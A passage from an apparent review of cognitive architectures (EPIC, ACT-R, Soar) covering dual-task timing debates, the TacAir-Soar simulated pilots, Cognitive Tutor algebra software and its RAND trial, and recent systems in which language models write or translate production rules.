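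The two theories should make different predictions when the thinking takes longer. Byrne and Anderson showed people three digits, such as 3 4 7. People indicated with one hand whether the first two added up to the third, and they also said aloud the sum or the product of the first and last. Half of the participants could answer in either order. No eye or hand limit required them to do one calculation after the other, yet their second answer came 57 milliseconds later than the sum of their times for the two tasks done separately. Two other arithmetic experiments also showed very little overlap between the tasks.

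ACT-R explains this result without an extra strategy. Each answer depends on recalling facts, and in the version Byrne and Anderson used, a rule waiting for a fact held up the other rules. Keeping both tasks in mind also spread attention over more items, which lowered each fact's activation and slowed recall. EPIC could reproduce the times with a cautious strategy, but Byrne and Anderson saw no reason for people to choose one when it only prolonged the experiment. They did not claim to have refuted EPIC, because parallel thinking is optional in it, so "it makes no firm predictions".

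A defender of EPIC could answer that the people who saw the three digits had 200 practice trials before the test, far fewer than Schumacher's participants, and practice was one of the five conditions. But EPIC has no account of learning, so it can't predict how much practice arithmetic would need, which makes this answer hard to test.

Later experiments mostly suggest that a bottleneck remains. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) reports two experiments that reduced confounding effects present in the earlier work and found statistically significant interference. Carrier Management (March 2026) described a study in which people practiced two tasks for up to 12 days. They became faster and made fewer errors, but the psychologist Torsten Schubert concluded that the mental processes still did not run completely in parallel.

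These results are less damaging to EPIC than they seem, because learning brings the two theories' predictions close together. In ACT-R, practice merges rules until choosing a response takes a single 50-millisecond cycle. Two tasks then interfere only when both need that cycle at nearly the same moment, and the expected delay is often under 10 milliseconds. Schumacher's participants slowed by 11 and 4 milliseconds. With differences this small, it is hard to tell whether two rules ever fire together.

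Threaded cognition, which Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen published in 2008, extended ACT-R's approach and removed the executive rules that EPIC uses. Each task is a thread that uses a module when it is free and releases it as soon as possible. If two threads both have a rule ready, the one that has waited longer goes first. Tasks can therefore interleave without special rules for each combination, so a modeler has fewer strategies to choose from than in EPIC.

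### What a good fit shows

In *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), Meyer and Kieras argued from EPIC's close fit to the data that people can apply the rules of several tasks at once. ACT-R fits much of the same data without applying rules in parallel, so the fit alone cannot support that claim.

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler, the main advocate of the bottleneck, made the general argument in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000). They pointed out that a good fit leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a theory. The reader must also know which results the theory could not have fitted, because matching the data is no evidence for a theory that can match anything. The measurements must be precise enough to rule those results out, and the results must have been plausible beforehand. If nobody would have expected anything else,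 a correct prediction is weak evidence.

The modelers' best replies address the first point. Kieras and Meyer had already argued in 1995 that their models cannot fit just any data, because no plausible change to the timings could make the first tracking model fit. Meyer and Kieras added that their model of the 1979 experiment had fewer adjustable values than there were reliable differences in the data. Byrne and Anderson set their values using data from single tasks or long gaps and predicted the rest.

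These constraints are real, but they apply more to strategies than to architectures. When the first tracking model failed, Kieras and Meyer changed the strategy and kept EPIC. No result in that experiment would have counted against parallel rules. The objection applies less to Byrne and Anderson's method, because one set of numbers has to work in a situation that was not used to choose it. Even with that method, the modeler decides how the two tasks share the rules.

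EPIC's strongest support comes from predictions that could easily have failed. Meyer and Kieras correctly predicted that individuals would differ, that training would change how people overlap tasks, and that the delay would nearly vanish under the right conditions. A simple bottleneck model with no room for strategy would not have predicted the first two. The results are evidence that people schedule tasks flexibly, which ACT-R's models now assume as well, but they are much weaker evidence that the mind can fire several rules at once.

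### Following the eyes

Recording more of what people do can limit a modeler's freedom. Response times give one number per answer, while an eye tracker shows where a person looked and in what order, and a strategy has to match all of it. EPIC suits this data because it simulates where the eyes point and what they can see from there. The three papers since 2010 in the project's list, *EPIC Articles and other Resources*, are all about how people search a display.

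This work on visual search began in 1997, when Anthony Hornof and Kieras modeled people looking for a word in a computer menu. Models that checked one item at a time, strictly from the top or at random, did not match the search times. A model that took in several items with each glance and mixed the two orders fit better. In 2014 Kieras and Hornof showed that a model predicts searches among many icons better when it includes how quickly color, size and shape become unrecognizable away from the center of gaze. They also built a simpler version that interface designers could use. Kieras argued in 2019 that these limits of peripheral vision, together with eye movements and a simple strategy, can explain standard results on visual search without a separate mechanism of attention.

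Hornof's group also returned to the cockpit task, adding eye tracking and sounds that announced new objects on the radar display. In 2014 Yunfeng Zhang and Hornof used a computer cluster to run many strategies for the task, instead of the one or two that a modeler would normally write, and compared the results with those of individual people. This comes close to what Roberts and Pashler had asked for, since it shows the range of results the architecture can produce as well as the one that fits the data. Kieras has also extended EPIC's hearing to model people following one of two voices speaking at once.

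## Rule systems in use: simulated pilots and algebra tutors

Kieras and Meyer wrote their cockpit rules to explain how people perform. Two other groups wrote rules by hand for practical use outside the laboratory. Laird and colleagues used Soar to build TacAir-Soar, which flies simulated military aircraft, and Anderson's group turned ACT into tutoring software that American schools use to teach algebra.

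### Pilots for a simulated war

Air forces train crews in linked simulators, and a realistic battle needs many more aircraft than there are people to fly them. Most computer-controlled forces in the 1990s were semi-automated, meaning that a higher level of command made any decision that called for judgment. In TacAir-Soar, each simulated pilot makes its own decisions, using only the information a real pilot would get from instruments and radio.

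Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that TacAir-Soar could carry out most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Its biggest test was the Synthetic Theater of War 1997 (STOW-97), a continuous 48-hour training exercise in which it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft.

The programmers got the knowledge for the rules from official doctrine and interviews with experts. Doctrine alone would not have been enough. Kleiner's *Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence* describes the same problem with the simulated commanders that another team built for the STOW program. The manuals described in general terms what a commander must do, but not the thinking behind the decisions, so the sponsor had to fund a separate effort to collect that knowledge.

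Wray and Laird (2011), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, count more than 450 subtasks in the resulting hierarchy, and these subtasks can be nested more than ten deep while the program runs. A cut-down version for research and teaching, which flies only a few kinds of mission, has 591 rules, which they describe as an order of magnitude fewer than in the full system. The full system must therefore have had several thousand.

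The programmers left chunking off, as was common in large Soar programs. Yost (1992) gives a reason in *TAQL*, a thesis on a tool for writing such programs. Soar users often reported that it was much harder to build a system that learned correctly than one that performed correctly without learning. As in the eight puzzle, whether a system learned correctly depended on its representation, and nobody yet understood well which representations were safe for learning. When Wray and Laird later prepared the cut-down version for learning, they had to delete 4 of its rules and change 24.

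### One intercept

Suppose two planes are on patrol, a lead and a wing, and enemy aircraft enter the area. The lead selects an operator for intercepting them. No rule can carry out an intercept directly, so Soar opens a substate, as it did for *fetch* in the robot example, and the decision works its way down:

```
fly the patrol
  intercept the enemy
    get within range
      turn to a heading
```

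Only the last operator produces a command to the aircraft. The lead then makes few decisions until it is close enough to fire. At that point, it steers into a position from which the missile can launch, fires, waits for the missile to clear the plane, and picks a course that keeps the enemy on radar while the missile is in flight.

The lead must also choose a tactic, and Wray and Laird give a simplified set of three:

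| Is deadly force allowed? | Planes in the area | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| No | any number | try to scare the enemy away |
| Yes | at least as many friendly as enemy | offensive attack |
| Yes | more enemy than friendly | defensive attack |

To use the last two rows, the lead must count planes. It has to work out which side each plane is on and exclude noncombatants, and it must often remember what it learned about a plane earlier. An operator therefore stores the count in working memory, where it stays until something removes it.

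Suppose the lead counts two friendly planes and three enemy planes and starts a defensive attack. When one enemy plane flees, the sides are equal, so the lead should switch to an offensive attack, and its wing may be acting on the expectation that it will. But the lead's stored count of enemy planes is still three, so it continues the defensive attack.

A programmer can prevent this with a rule that deletes the count when an enemy plane leaves. But other events could also make the count wrong, and the same is true of every other stored conclusion in the hierarchy. The programmer has to foresee each event, at any level, that could invalidate something stored several levels below. This makes it much harder to work on one part of the task at a time, which was supposed to be the benefit of dividing it.

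Wray and Laird moved the job of keeping different levels consistent into the architecture. Soar now tracks which higher-level facts a substate's stored conclusions depend on. If one of those facts changes, Soar removes the substate, and the agent starts that piece of reasoning again. Soar has worked this way since version 8. In the cut-down TacAir-Soar, 44 rules that had existed only to maintain consistency became unnecessary, and the total number of rules fell from 591 to 539. The wing's computing time fell by 83% and the lead's by 39%, though part of the wing's gain came from a separate change that stopped it from issuing the same command twice.

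The conversion took 235 additions, deletions and changes. Some old rules depended on the inconsistencies and had to be rewritten. Wray and Laird did not convert the full system, a task they expected to take many months.

They also ran the new version on a simple program that stacks three blocks, and found a gap in the program's rules that nobody had noticed. The rules for starting a subtask all assumed that the gripper was empty, because the old version of Soar never interrupted a subtask halfway. The new version could, so the program needed 16 more rules for choosing what to do with a block already in the gripper. The original program could not have solved any problem that began with the gripper holding a block. Hand-written rules cover the situations their programmers thought of, and a program can run correctly for a long time without meeting one they missed.

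### Flying with people

In July 1998, the Air Force used TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner '98, a five-day exercise for fighter crews and air controllers. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that the system flew more than 200 sorties, mostly attacks on enemy air defenses and airfields. This was the first time its simulated aircraft had flown as friendly forces close to people in simulators.

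On the first two days of the exercise, TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did, although their mission was to bomb targets. The trainees escorting them had let enemy fighters through, so the simulated pilots abandoned their targets to defend themselves. By the end of the week, the trainees protected them well enough that they almost always reached their targets. The rules thus let the simulated pilots adapt when a mission went wrong, which a fixed script would have handled badly.

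A pilot who had lost sight of the flight leader once joined up with a TacAir-Soar plane by mistake and followed it for some distance. Nielsen and colleagues offer this as evidence that the program was hard to tell from a person. The evidence is weak because the pilot saw only the outside of an aircraft in level flight, which did not test the program's judgment. The paper is also by the president of the company that was marketing TacAir-Soar and two people who had worked on bringing it into the Air Force. The most useful criticism came from observers in high-fidelity simulators, who could see jerky flight corrections that had gone unnoticed in larger exercises.

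People could also check why the program acted as it did. The developers linked rules to the doctrine or interview behind them, so an officer who questioned a maneuver could look up its source. Users could inspect an agent's decisions as it ran, but the experts who evaluated the system found that this was still not enough, because a list of sensor readings did not show how the agent had interpreted the situation. The developers added a display that put the agent's picture of the battle next to the decisions that followed from it.

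The system was much more limited in language than in flying. In *Communication with Intelligent Agents*, Nielsen, Koss and colleagues explain that it matched radio messages against more than 200 templates, such as "check in with *controller* on *frequency* at *location*". It could not understand a paraphrase that had no template. This worked because military pilots already speak in standard phrases. In a demonstration later in 1998, a new pilot could lead simulated planes into combat after five minutes of training in the vocabulary.

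In the same demonstration, a human leader used imprecise wording, and the simulated wingman drifted out of sight. When the leader told it to turn to heading 270, the wingman acknowledged the message, asked for an authentication code and kept flying the way it was going, because procedure required it to verify unknown directives. The leader gave the code, and the wingman turned and rejoined. Its behavior was odd for a wingman but correct according to its rules, and anyone could find out which rule was responsible.

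### Checking a student's algebra

Anderson's tutors use production rules to interpret a student's actions, whereas TacAir-Soar uses them to choose its own. The tutors started in the 1980s as a test of ACT\*. If a skill consists of production rules, a program that contains those rules should be able to follow a student through a problem and identify which ones the student lacks. The first tutors taught geometry proofs and LISP programming. In the 1990s, Anderson's group developed an algebra tutor with Pittsburgh schools, and Carnegie Learning sold it as the Cognitive Tutor.

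The method for following a student is called model tracing. Take the equation 4*x* + 6 = 26 and a simplified set of four rules:

- *Subtract*: if a number is added to the *x* term, subtract that number from both sides.
- *Divide*: if the *x* term is alone and has a multiplier, divide both sides by the multiplier.
- *Divide first*: if the *x* term has a multiplier and a number is added to it, divide every term by the multiplier.
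- *Wrong sign*: if a number is added to the *x* term, move it to the other side without changing its sign.

The fourth rule is deliberately faulty. Authors of tutors write such rules, known as buggy rules, after studying the mistakes that students make. At each step, the program works out what every matching rule would produce and compares the results with what the student typed:

| Student types | Rules that produce it | Response |
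|---|---|---|
| 4*x* = 20 | *Subtract* | accepts the step |
| *x* + 1.5 = 6.5 | *Divide first* | accepts the step |
| 4*x* = 32 | *Wrong sign* | rejects it and explains the mistake |
| *x* = 5 | *Subtract*, then *Divide* | accepts it, if the program searches two steps ahead |
| 2*x* + 3 = 13 | none | rejects it without an explanation |

The last line is correct algebra, since the student has divided everything by 2. But none of the four rules does that, so the program treats it as a mistake. An author has to add a rule for every legitimate way of solving a problem, or limit the possible ways by restricting how students enter their answers. Searching further ahead helps the program follow students who skip steps, but the number of paths grows with each step, as it does in a puzzle.

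When the student asks for a hint, the program finds a rule that applies to the current line and displays the text attached to that rule. The author wrote the text for the rule rather than for a particular problem, so the same hint works for hundreds of equations.

### Estimating what a student has learned

Model tracing identifies which rule a student used or should have used. A second method, knowledge tracing, uses this record to estimate which rules the student has mastered. Albert Corbett and Anderson published the standard version in 1995. It assumes that a student either knows a rule or doesn't, and it keeps a probability *L* that the student does. Three more numbers belong to each rule:

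- *S*, the chance of a slip, which is a mistake by a student who knows the rule;
- *G*, the chance that a student who doesn't know the rule guesses correctly;
- *T*, the chance of learning the rule from one opportunity to use it.

After a correct step, the program first revises *L* by Bayes' rule:

L given a correct step = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

After a mistake, *S* takes the place of 1 − *S*, and 1 − *G* takes the place of *G*. The program then allows for what the student may have learned from the step itself:

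new L = revised L + (1 − revised L) × T

Suppose *L* is 0.4 for *Subtract*, with *S* at 0.1, *G* at 0.2 and *T* at 0.1. The student gets the step right. The revised value is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.775. Had the student got it wrong, the revised value would have been 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.077, and the final one 0.17. Here are two students over several steps:

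| Step | Student A | *L* | Student B | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.775 | wrong | 0.17 |
| 2 | right | 0.945 | right | 0.53 |
| 3 | right | 0.989 | right | 0.85 |
| 4 | | | right | 0.967 |

The tutor usually treats a rule as mastered when *L* reaches 0.95, which takes Student A three steps and Student B four. Until then, it keeps choosing problems that need the rule. Once the student has mastered all the rules in a section, the tutor moves them to the next one.

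The update has no term for forgetting, so a mastered rule stays mastered. This is simpler than ACT-R itself, in which unused memory chunks lose activation. The estimates also depend on the tutor's author having divided the skill correctly. If *Subtract* is really two skills, one for positive numbers and one for negative, a student could reach 0.95 on easy cases and still fail on the others.

Anderson's group used the LISP tutor to test the theory. When they plotted students' errors exercise by exercise, the errors rose and fell, because each exercise mixed old skills with new ones. When they plotted errors by how many times the student had already had to use each rule, the errors fell fairly smoothly. This is good evidence that the rules were about the right size to describe what students were learning.

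### The RAND trial

For years, there was little sound evidence on whether the algebra course worked. The US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse (2009) reviewed 14 studies of it and found that only one met its standards.

RAND, a research institute, used a federal grant awarded in 2007 to run a much larger trial in about 150 schools in seven states. John Pane and colleagues matched similar schools in pairs and randomly picked one of each pair to adopt the course, while the other kept its existing algebra curriculum. The trial lasted two years and covered middle and high schools.

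In the first year, the course had no detectable effect on algebra test scores. In the second, high school students who took it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison schools, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was about as large but not statistically significant. The What Works Clearinghouse's official review, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), covers the high schools and gives the trial's design its highest rating.

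Carnegie Learning announced the result in a press release, *Rare Government Study Concludes Curriculum Doubles Student Algebra Gains* (2013). An extra 0.2 standard deviations doubles the gain only if students in ordinary courses also gain about 0.2 in a year, so the claim depends as much on how little scores normally rise as on the course. Fisher (2013) raised a different concern, that studies like this one encourage general conclusions when the useful question is for whom and where a course works.

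The trial cannot show how much the rules contributed, because the schools adopted the course's computer sessions, classroom teaching, textbook and teacher training together. The software's logs do not fit well with the explanation that results improved in the second year because teachers had learned to use the course as its designers intended. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, found that students often moved on from a section without having shown mastery and worked through units out of order. Both were considerably more common in the second year, when the course had its effect.

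The main purpose of knowledge tracing is to move students on only after mastery, but the course did best when schools followed this rule less. Mastery may still matter, since the schools also differed between years in other ways, and teachers may have had good reasons to move a class along. The trial is evidence for a course that includes a rule-based tutor, but only indirect evidence for the tutor's methods.

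It does show that the software could run in ordinary schools for two years, with teachers who had not helped build it. Carnegie Learning later renamed the software MATHia and extended it to other courses.

### What the rules cost to write

Developers of intelligent tutors have commonly estimated that each hour of instruction takes 200 to 300 hours to build. That includes the problems, screens and hints as well as the rules, and assumes people who know both the subject and the programming. An algebra course can justify that much work because the same equations come up in every school. The What Works Clearinghouse's 2009 review lists the software and textbook together at about $68 per student.

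Yost measured the work more directly for Soar. TAQL is a language that lets a programmer describe problem spaces and operators and then translates the description into Soar rules. Three doctoral students used it to build 31 small and large systems and logged their time. Two of the tasks already had expert systems that other researchers had built with specialized tools, so Yost could compare the hours:

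| Task | Length of task description | Specialized tool | TAQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a device would survive an electromagnetic pulse | 6,800 words | 81 hours | 15 hours |
| Design an elevator to fit a building | 16,281 words | 46 hours | 35 hours |

The comparison is somewhat biased in TAQL's favor. Its main developer built both TAQL versions and had written both task descriptions more than a year earlier. Yost converted 13.5 working days to get the figure of 81 hours. All the TAQL systems were first prototypes, which only had to pass a set of test cases.

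Even so, 35 hours is not long for a program that designs elevators, which suggests that writing rules is not the slow part once somebody has specified exactly what they should do. The elevator task came with a 16,000-word description of this kind, but nobody had one for flying a combat mission. For TacAir-Soar, the work was getting the knowledge out of pilots and then finding the interactions between rules that no pilot would think to mention.

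van Lent and Laird, in *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, looked for a way around the interviews. Normally an expert explains the task to a programmer, who turns the explanation into rules. But experts find it hard to describe everything relevant, and for skills like flying a plane or riding a bike they may not be able to describe it at all. An alternative is to record them doing it.

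Claude Sammut and colleagues had already tried this with a flight simulator. They recorded 30 flights along one fixed route, sampling the instruments and controls about 20 times a second, and had a program derive decision trees that set each control from the instrument readings. This failed until they divided the flight into seven stages with separate trees for each, because the same readings call for different actions in a climb and in a landing. The 28 resulting trees flew the route more smoothly than the people had, since they left out the small corrections made in individual flights, but they worked only for that route and aircraft.

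van Lent and Laird's program, Observo-Soar, learned operators instead, each with conditions for starting it, actions, and conditions for ending it. It ran its current rules alongside the expert and compared the two at every moment. Where they differed, it revised the rules. This is model tracing turned around, since the tutor makes the same comparison in order to correct the person. It did not remove the human labor altogether. The expert had to tell the program which goal each stretch of flying served, and a programmer still had to supply the vocabulary in which the program described what it saw.

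## Language models as a source of rules

Observo-Soar learned by watching an expert fly. Other Soar agents learn from instructions that a person types or speaks, an approach researchers call interactive task learning. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes an early agent of this kind, Instructo-Soar, which learned from typed English how to pick up a block. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (2016) describes a later agent, Rosie, which takes instructions through a chat window and controls a robot arm that moves foam blocks around a table.

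### What one lesson teaches

Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016), in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, work through a lesson on the verb "store". The table has a pantry and a stove, and the robot can pick things up, put them down, and open and close the pantry. Suppose the instructor has already taught it to move an object from one place to another, and now types "store the blue cylinder":

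1. The agent searches semantic memory for the verb "store", finds nothing, and creates a new operator with a slot for the object.
2. It doesn't know what the operator should achieve, so it asks for the goal. The instructor answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed.
3. No rule leads to that goal, so Soar reaches an impasse and the agent asks for an action. The instructor types "open the pantry", and the robot opens it. The agent asks again after each step until it reaches the goal.
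4. The agent recalls the starting situation from episodic memory and replays the steps internally to work out why they succeeded. Chunking turns this reasoning into rules.

From this one example, the agent could store any of the four objects from any of the four starting situations. It didn't open the pantry if it was already open. It also dropped useless steps, so when the instructor taught it to move the cylinder to the garbage by way of the pantry, it learned to move the cylinder straight to the garbage. Mohan and colleagues ran these tests in a simulation of the robot.

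The agent also learned the eight puzzle. The instructor described the legal moves and the goal, and the agent found solutions by searching ahead. The instructor's description provided the knowledge that had come from puzzle-specific rules in 1987, while the agent's ability to search came from rules that the programmers had written.

Later versions learned longer tasks. In *A Demonstration of Compositional Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning*, Mininger and Laird (2022) taught Rosie in a single session to patrol a simulated barracks. Inspecting a sentry post, for example, meant going there, turning on the lights, fetching an extinguisher, making sure a sentry was present and turning the lights off.

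This kind of teaching is much less work than writing rules by hand, but the instructor must know the task, use restricted English and be available to answer questions. A large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, could answer some of those questions instead.

In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources* (2022), Laird's group describes a simulated office robot that learned new tasks better by combining human instruction and its own search with answers from the language model GPT-3. But an answer that is sensible in general may not suit a particular robot in a particular room. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues therefore had the agent analyze the model's answers, have faulty ones repaired and select among them before learning. The agent completed 77 to 94% of tasks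 after learning them once, and 100% when a person also oversaw the answers.

In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024), Wray, Kirk and Laird used a language model to turn a problem stated in plain language into a semi-formal description for an existing reasoning system. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a project in which Soar is meant to control a robot while a language model translates and supplies knowledge, though the project had so far done little to integrate the two.

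### NL2GenSym: writing, running and revising rules

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, had language models write the Soar rules themselves. Their task was the water-jug puzzle, such as measuring 1 liter with unmarked jugs of 3 and 5 liters. (Fill the small jug, empty it into the large one, fill it again and top up the large one, which leaves 1 liter.) The system works in a loop:

1. A language model, the generator, receives the puzzle in plain English, along with passages on Soar's syntax, fragments of example rules and the best complete rule sets so far. It writes a set of rules.
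2. Soar runs the rules.
3. A second component, the critic, also uses a language model. It receives the rules, a trace of the run and the number of decision cycles, and suggests improvements.
4. The suggestions go into the generator's next prompt, and the system saves the best rules as examples.

Yuan and colleagues tested the loop on 100 puzzles, of which 30 were hard ones that need more than ten decision cycles. They stopped any run after 500,000 cycles and counted it as a failure. For comparison, they used a simple handwritten rule set and also asked models for rules without the loop, with that handwritten set as an example:

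| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Average cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 84% | 47% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20% | 20,344 |
| Qwen Max, one example | 66% | 47% | 20,669 |
| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 77% | 14 |
| Loop with Qwen Max | 91% | 87% | 16 |

The shortest solutions average 8 cycles. Without an example, neither model wrote any rules that worked.

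The loop made the rules more efficient. For jugs of 7 and 9 liters and a target of 1 liter, its 17th attempt produced rules that predict the result of each move, forbid returning to an earlier state and favor any move that reaches the goal immediately. These rules needed 17.5 cycles on average, compared with a minimum of 13. Without the critic, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the number of cycles returned to thousands of times the minimum.

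The gain in puzzles solved is smaller than it looks. The loop started from handwritten rules that solved all 70 puzzles outside the hard group. It missed 7 of those puzzles with Gemini and 5 with Qwen, so its whole advantage came from the hard group. The models given only one example would have done better by copying it.

The baseline was also weak. It took 27,000 cycles on a puzzle that needs eight, which suggests nearly aimless search, and Yuan and colleagues did not compare the loop with Soar's own planning and chunking. Their reference material included the Soar project's water-jug programs, some of which use look-ahead, so it is hard to say how much the models discovered on their own. Each puzzle also got its own rules, refined on that same puzzle.

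Yuan and colleagues point out that the smaller Gemini model in the loop beat the larger one outside it, and conclude that good design can matter more than size. Only the smaller model got feedback and repeated attempts, so the comparison shows the value of the loop but little about the effect of size. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle is a well-defined theoretical task, that the loop takes a lot of computation, and that successive attempts don't always improve.

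### CogRec: asking when Soar reaches an impasse

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Soar to recommend films and local businesses. It starts with about 500 rules that the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote from general prompts, and after that it consults the model only when Soar reaches an impasse. For example, one rule might suggest *Dune* because of its genre while another suggests *The Godfather* because of its rating. CogRec then turns the contents of working memory into a prompt that lists the user's tastes, the films already watched, the two candidates and the reason for the tie, and asks the model to choose one and give numbered reasons.

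The program then turns the reasons into the conditions of a new rule and the choice into its action. In another of their examples, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk. The stored rule replaces the film and genre with variables, so if the user likes a genre and a candidate belongs to it, the rule proposes that candidate.

Hu and colleagues attribute this step to chunking, but chunking depends on a trace of Soar's own rule firings, and the language model's reasoning produces no such trace. CogRec relies on the model's stated reasons, which may be incomplete or may not be what led to the choice. A more basic problem is that the printed example proposes every film in a genre the user likes without preferring any, so it would not break a tie between two cyberpunk films.

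CogRec was nevertheless the most accurate system on three public sets of user ratings. This is how often the item that a user chose next was among its ten recommendations:

| System | MovieLens films | Amazon films | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar with about 20 handwritten rules | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 29.0% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT4Rec, another system based on a language model | 29.6% | 32.6% | 21.1% |
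| CogRec | 31.2% | 34.0% | 22.5% |

The ratings are real, but Soar added only about two percentage points to what the language model achieved alone. The comparison with handwritten rules is uninformative, because 20 rules are very few for thousands of films. The clearest benefit is that CogRec queried the model less and less as it stored rules. With chunking off, it kept querying the model, and its accuracy fell almost to that of DeepSeek alone. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the stored rules were wrong.

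### NL2CA: rules from interviews with drivers

In *NL2CA*, people supply the knowledge and the language model mainly translates it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) had 34 people drive through three situations in virtual reality and then interviewed them about their decisions. The situations were a car cutting in on a crowded highway, a pedestrian crossing during a right turn, and another car moving over while the driver overtakes.

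The system first translates each passage of an interview into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. A statement of the form "whenever *a* holds, *b* holds" corresponds directly to a production rule. Statements with "until" or "eventually" don't, so the system rejects them. One language model revises the translation while others criticize it. On a difficult benchmark, this method got 80.6% of translations right, compared with 63.9% for the model DeepSeek R1 alone and 94.4% for GPT-4 with a person helping.

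A language model then writes the rules for pyactr, a Python version of ACT-R. If a rule doesn't run, the system sends the error message back to the model. Finally, the system adjusts the rules' utilities with ACT-R's usual update, using a reward of 10 when the simulated driver does what a person did and 0 when it doesn't. This step reduces the influence of rules that drivers stated but did not follow.

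Deng and colleagues compared the result with an earlier model that researchers had built by hand. They also tried a version in which the language model filled in conditions that the drivers hadn't mentioned. These are the shares of successful runs:

| Situation | People | Handmade model | Rules from interviews | Interviews plus the language model's additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 54% | 25% | 59% | 12% |
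| Right turn | 84% | 75% | 86% | 77% |
| Overtaking | 86% | 96% | 91% | 64% |

The rules taken literally from the interviews with drivers succeeded about as often as people did, and their choices were the closest to people's on average. Additions from a language model's general knowledge of driving made the results worse in all three situations, probably because the extra conditions made the rules too narrow.

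The experiment is more realistic than a water-jug puzzle, but it covers only three scripted situations, the same ones the drivers had described. The program received an exact description of each scene instead of camera images. The handmade model more often had a rule for the situation it was in, and 99.5% of its reasoning succeeded, compared with 95.7% for the interview rules.

### Translating between ACT-R and Soar

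A language model could also save work by converting existing rules from one architecture to another. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, tried this in both directions with ChatGPT, on a program that counts. Each direction had six attempts. They report initial syntax errors of 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% from Soar to ACT-R, and every translation worked after experts had corrected the prompts over about two rounds. (The 72% can't be a share of six attempts, so it must count something else.)

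The errors included missing slots, malformed conditions and buffers that don't exist. Converting from Soar to ACT-R also requires extra rules to compare operators and open substates, which Soar does automatically. In the other direction, one ACT-R rule that tests several buffers may become a sequence of Soar operators.

Counting is a simple task, and Ganeriwala and colleagues list larger programs, especially those with perception and movement, as an open problem. They used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, which date from 2022 and 2024, so the error rates they found are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

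### Language models inside an architecture

Researchers have also borrowed from the architectures to build agents around language models. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, set out a framework for this, called CoALA. They start from the fact that production rules began as a way of rewriting strings of symbols. A language model also changes a string, by extending it, but it assigns probabilities to possible continuations instead of following a list of rules. Soar added memories and a decision procedure to production rules, and CoALA adds them to a language model:

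| Part | In Soar | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | triples that describe the situation | text and variables that a program keeps between calls to the model |
| Semantic memory | stored facts | notes and documents that the program can search |
| Episodic memory | snapshots of past states | records of past events |
| Procedural memory | rules | the model's internal parameters and the program's code |
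| Decision cycle | rules propose and compare operators, and a fixed procedure selects one | the model proposes and sometimes compares actions, and the program carries one out |

The memories are necessary because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs for the skills it acquires and stores them for later use. The simulated characters in Generative Agents retrieve memories based on how recent, important and relevant they are, a method that resembles ACT-R's activation.

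Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between rules and language models is limited, because a person can read a production rule but not the billions of numbers in a language model. They also warn that letting an agent write new procedures is much riskier than letting it store facts, because a new procedure can introduce bugs or let the agent get around its designers' intentions. Anderson gave a similar reason in 1982 for thinking that people first store what they learn as facts.

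CoALA classifies agents but does not test whether the parts borrowed from cognitive architectures help them. Three of the five agents that Sumers and colleagues compare in detail only propose an action, with no evaluation or selection step. Such an agent has no equivalent of Soar's tie impasse, so it gets no signal that its knowledge is insufficient.

### What has carried over

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared 10 older architectures, mechanism by mechanism, with 8 general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialized systems, up to July 26, 2026. For each mechanism, they identified the information it uses, what triggers it and what it changes. They then graded the modern version from 0 (a shared idea) to 4 (a mechanism that experience adjusts). A stored plan that never affects what the agent does would get a low grade, regardless of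 what its developers call it.

By this standard, a lot has carried over, though often because developers arrived at similar solutions independently. The results for the three architectures were:

| Architecture | What some modern agents do | What none of the reviewed agents combines |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | learn from results what to store, retrieve or discard | activation, recall time and the value of actions in one set of equations |
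| Soar | diagnose failures, recover in a separate copy of their work, learn from failed attempts | a typed impasse, an isolated substate and a rule compiled from its resolution |
| EPIC | schedule work according to the budget or the load on the system | one scheme for interrupting work across different resources and risks |

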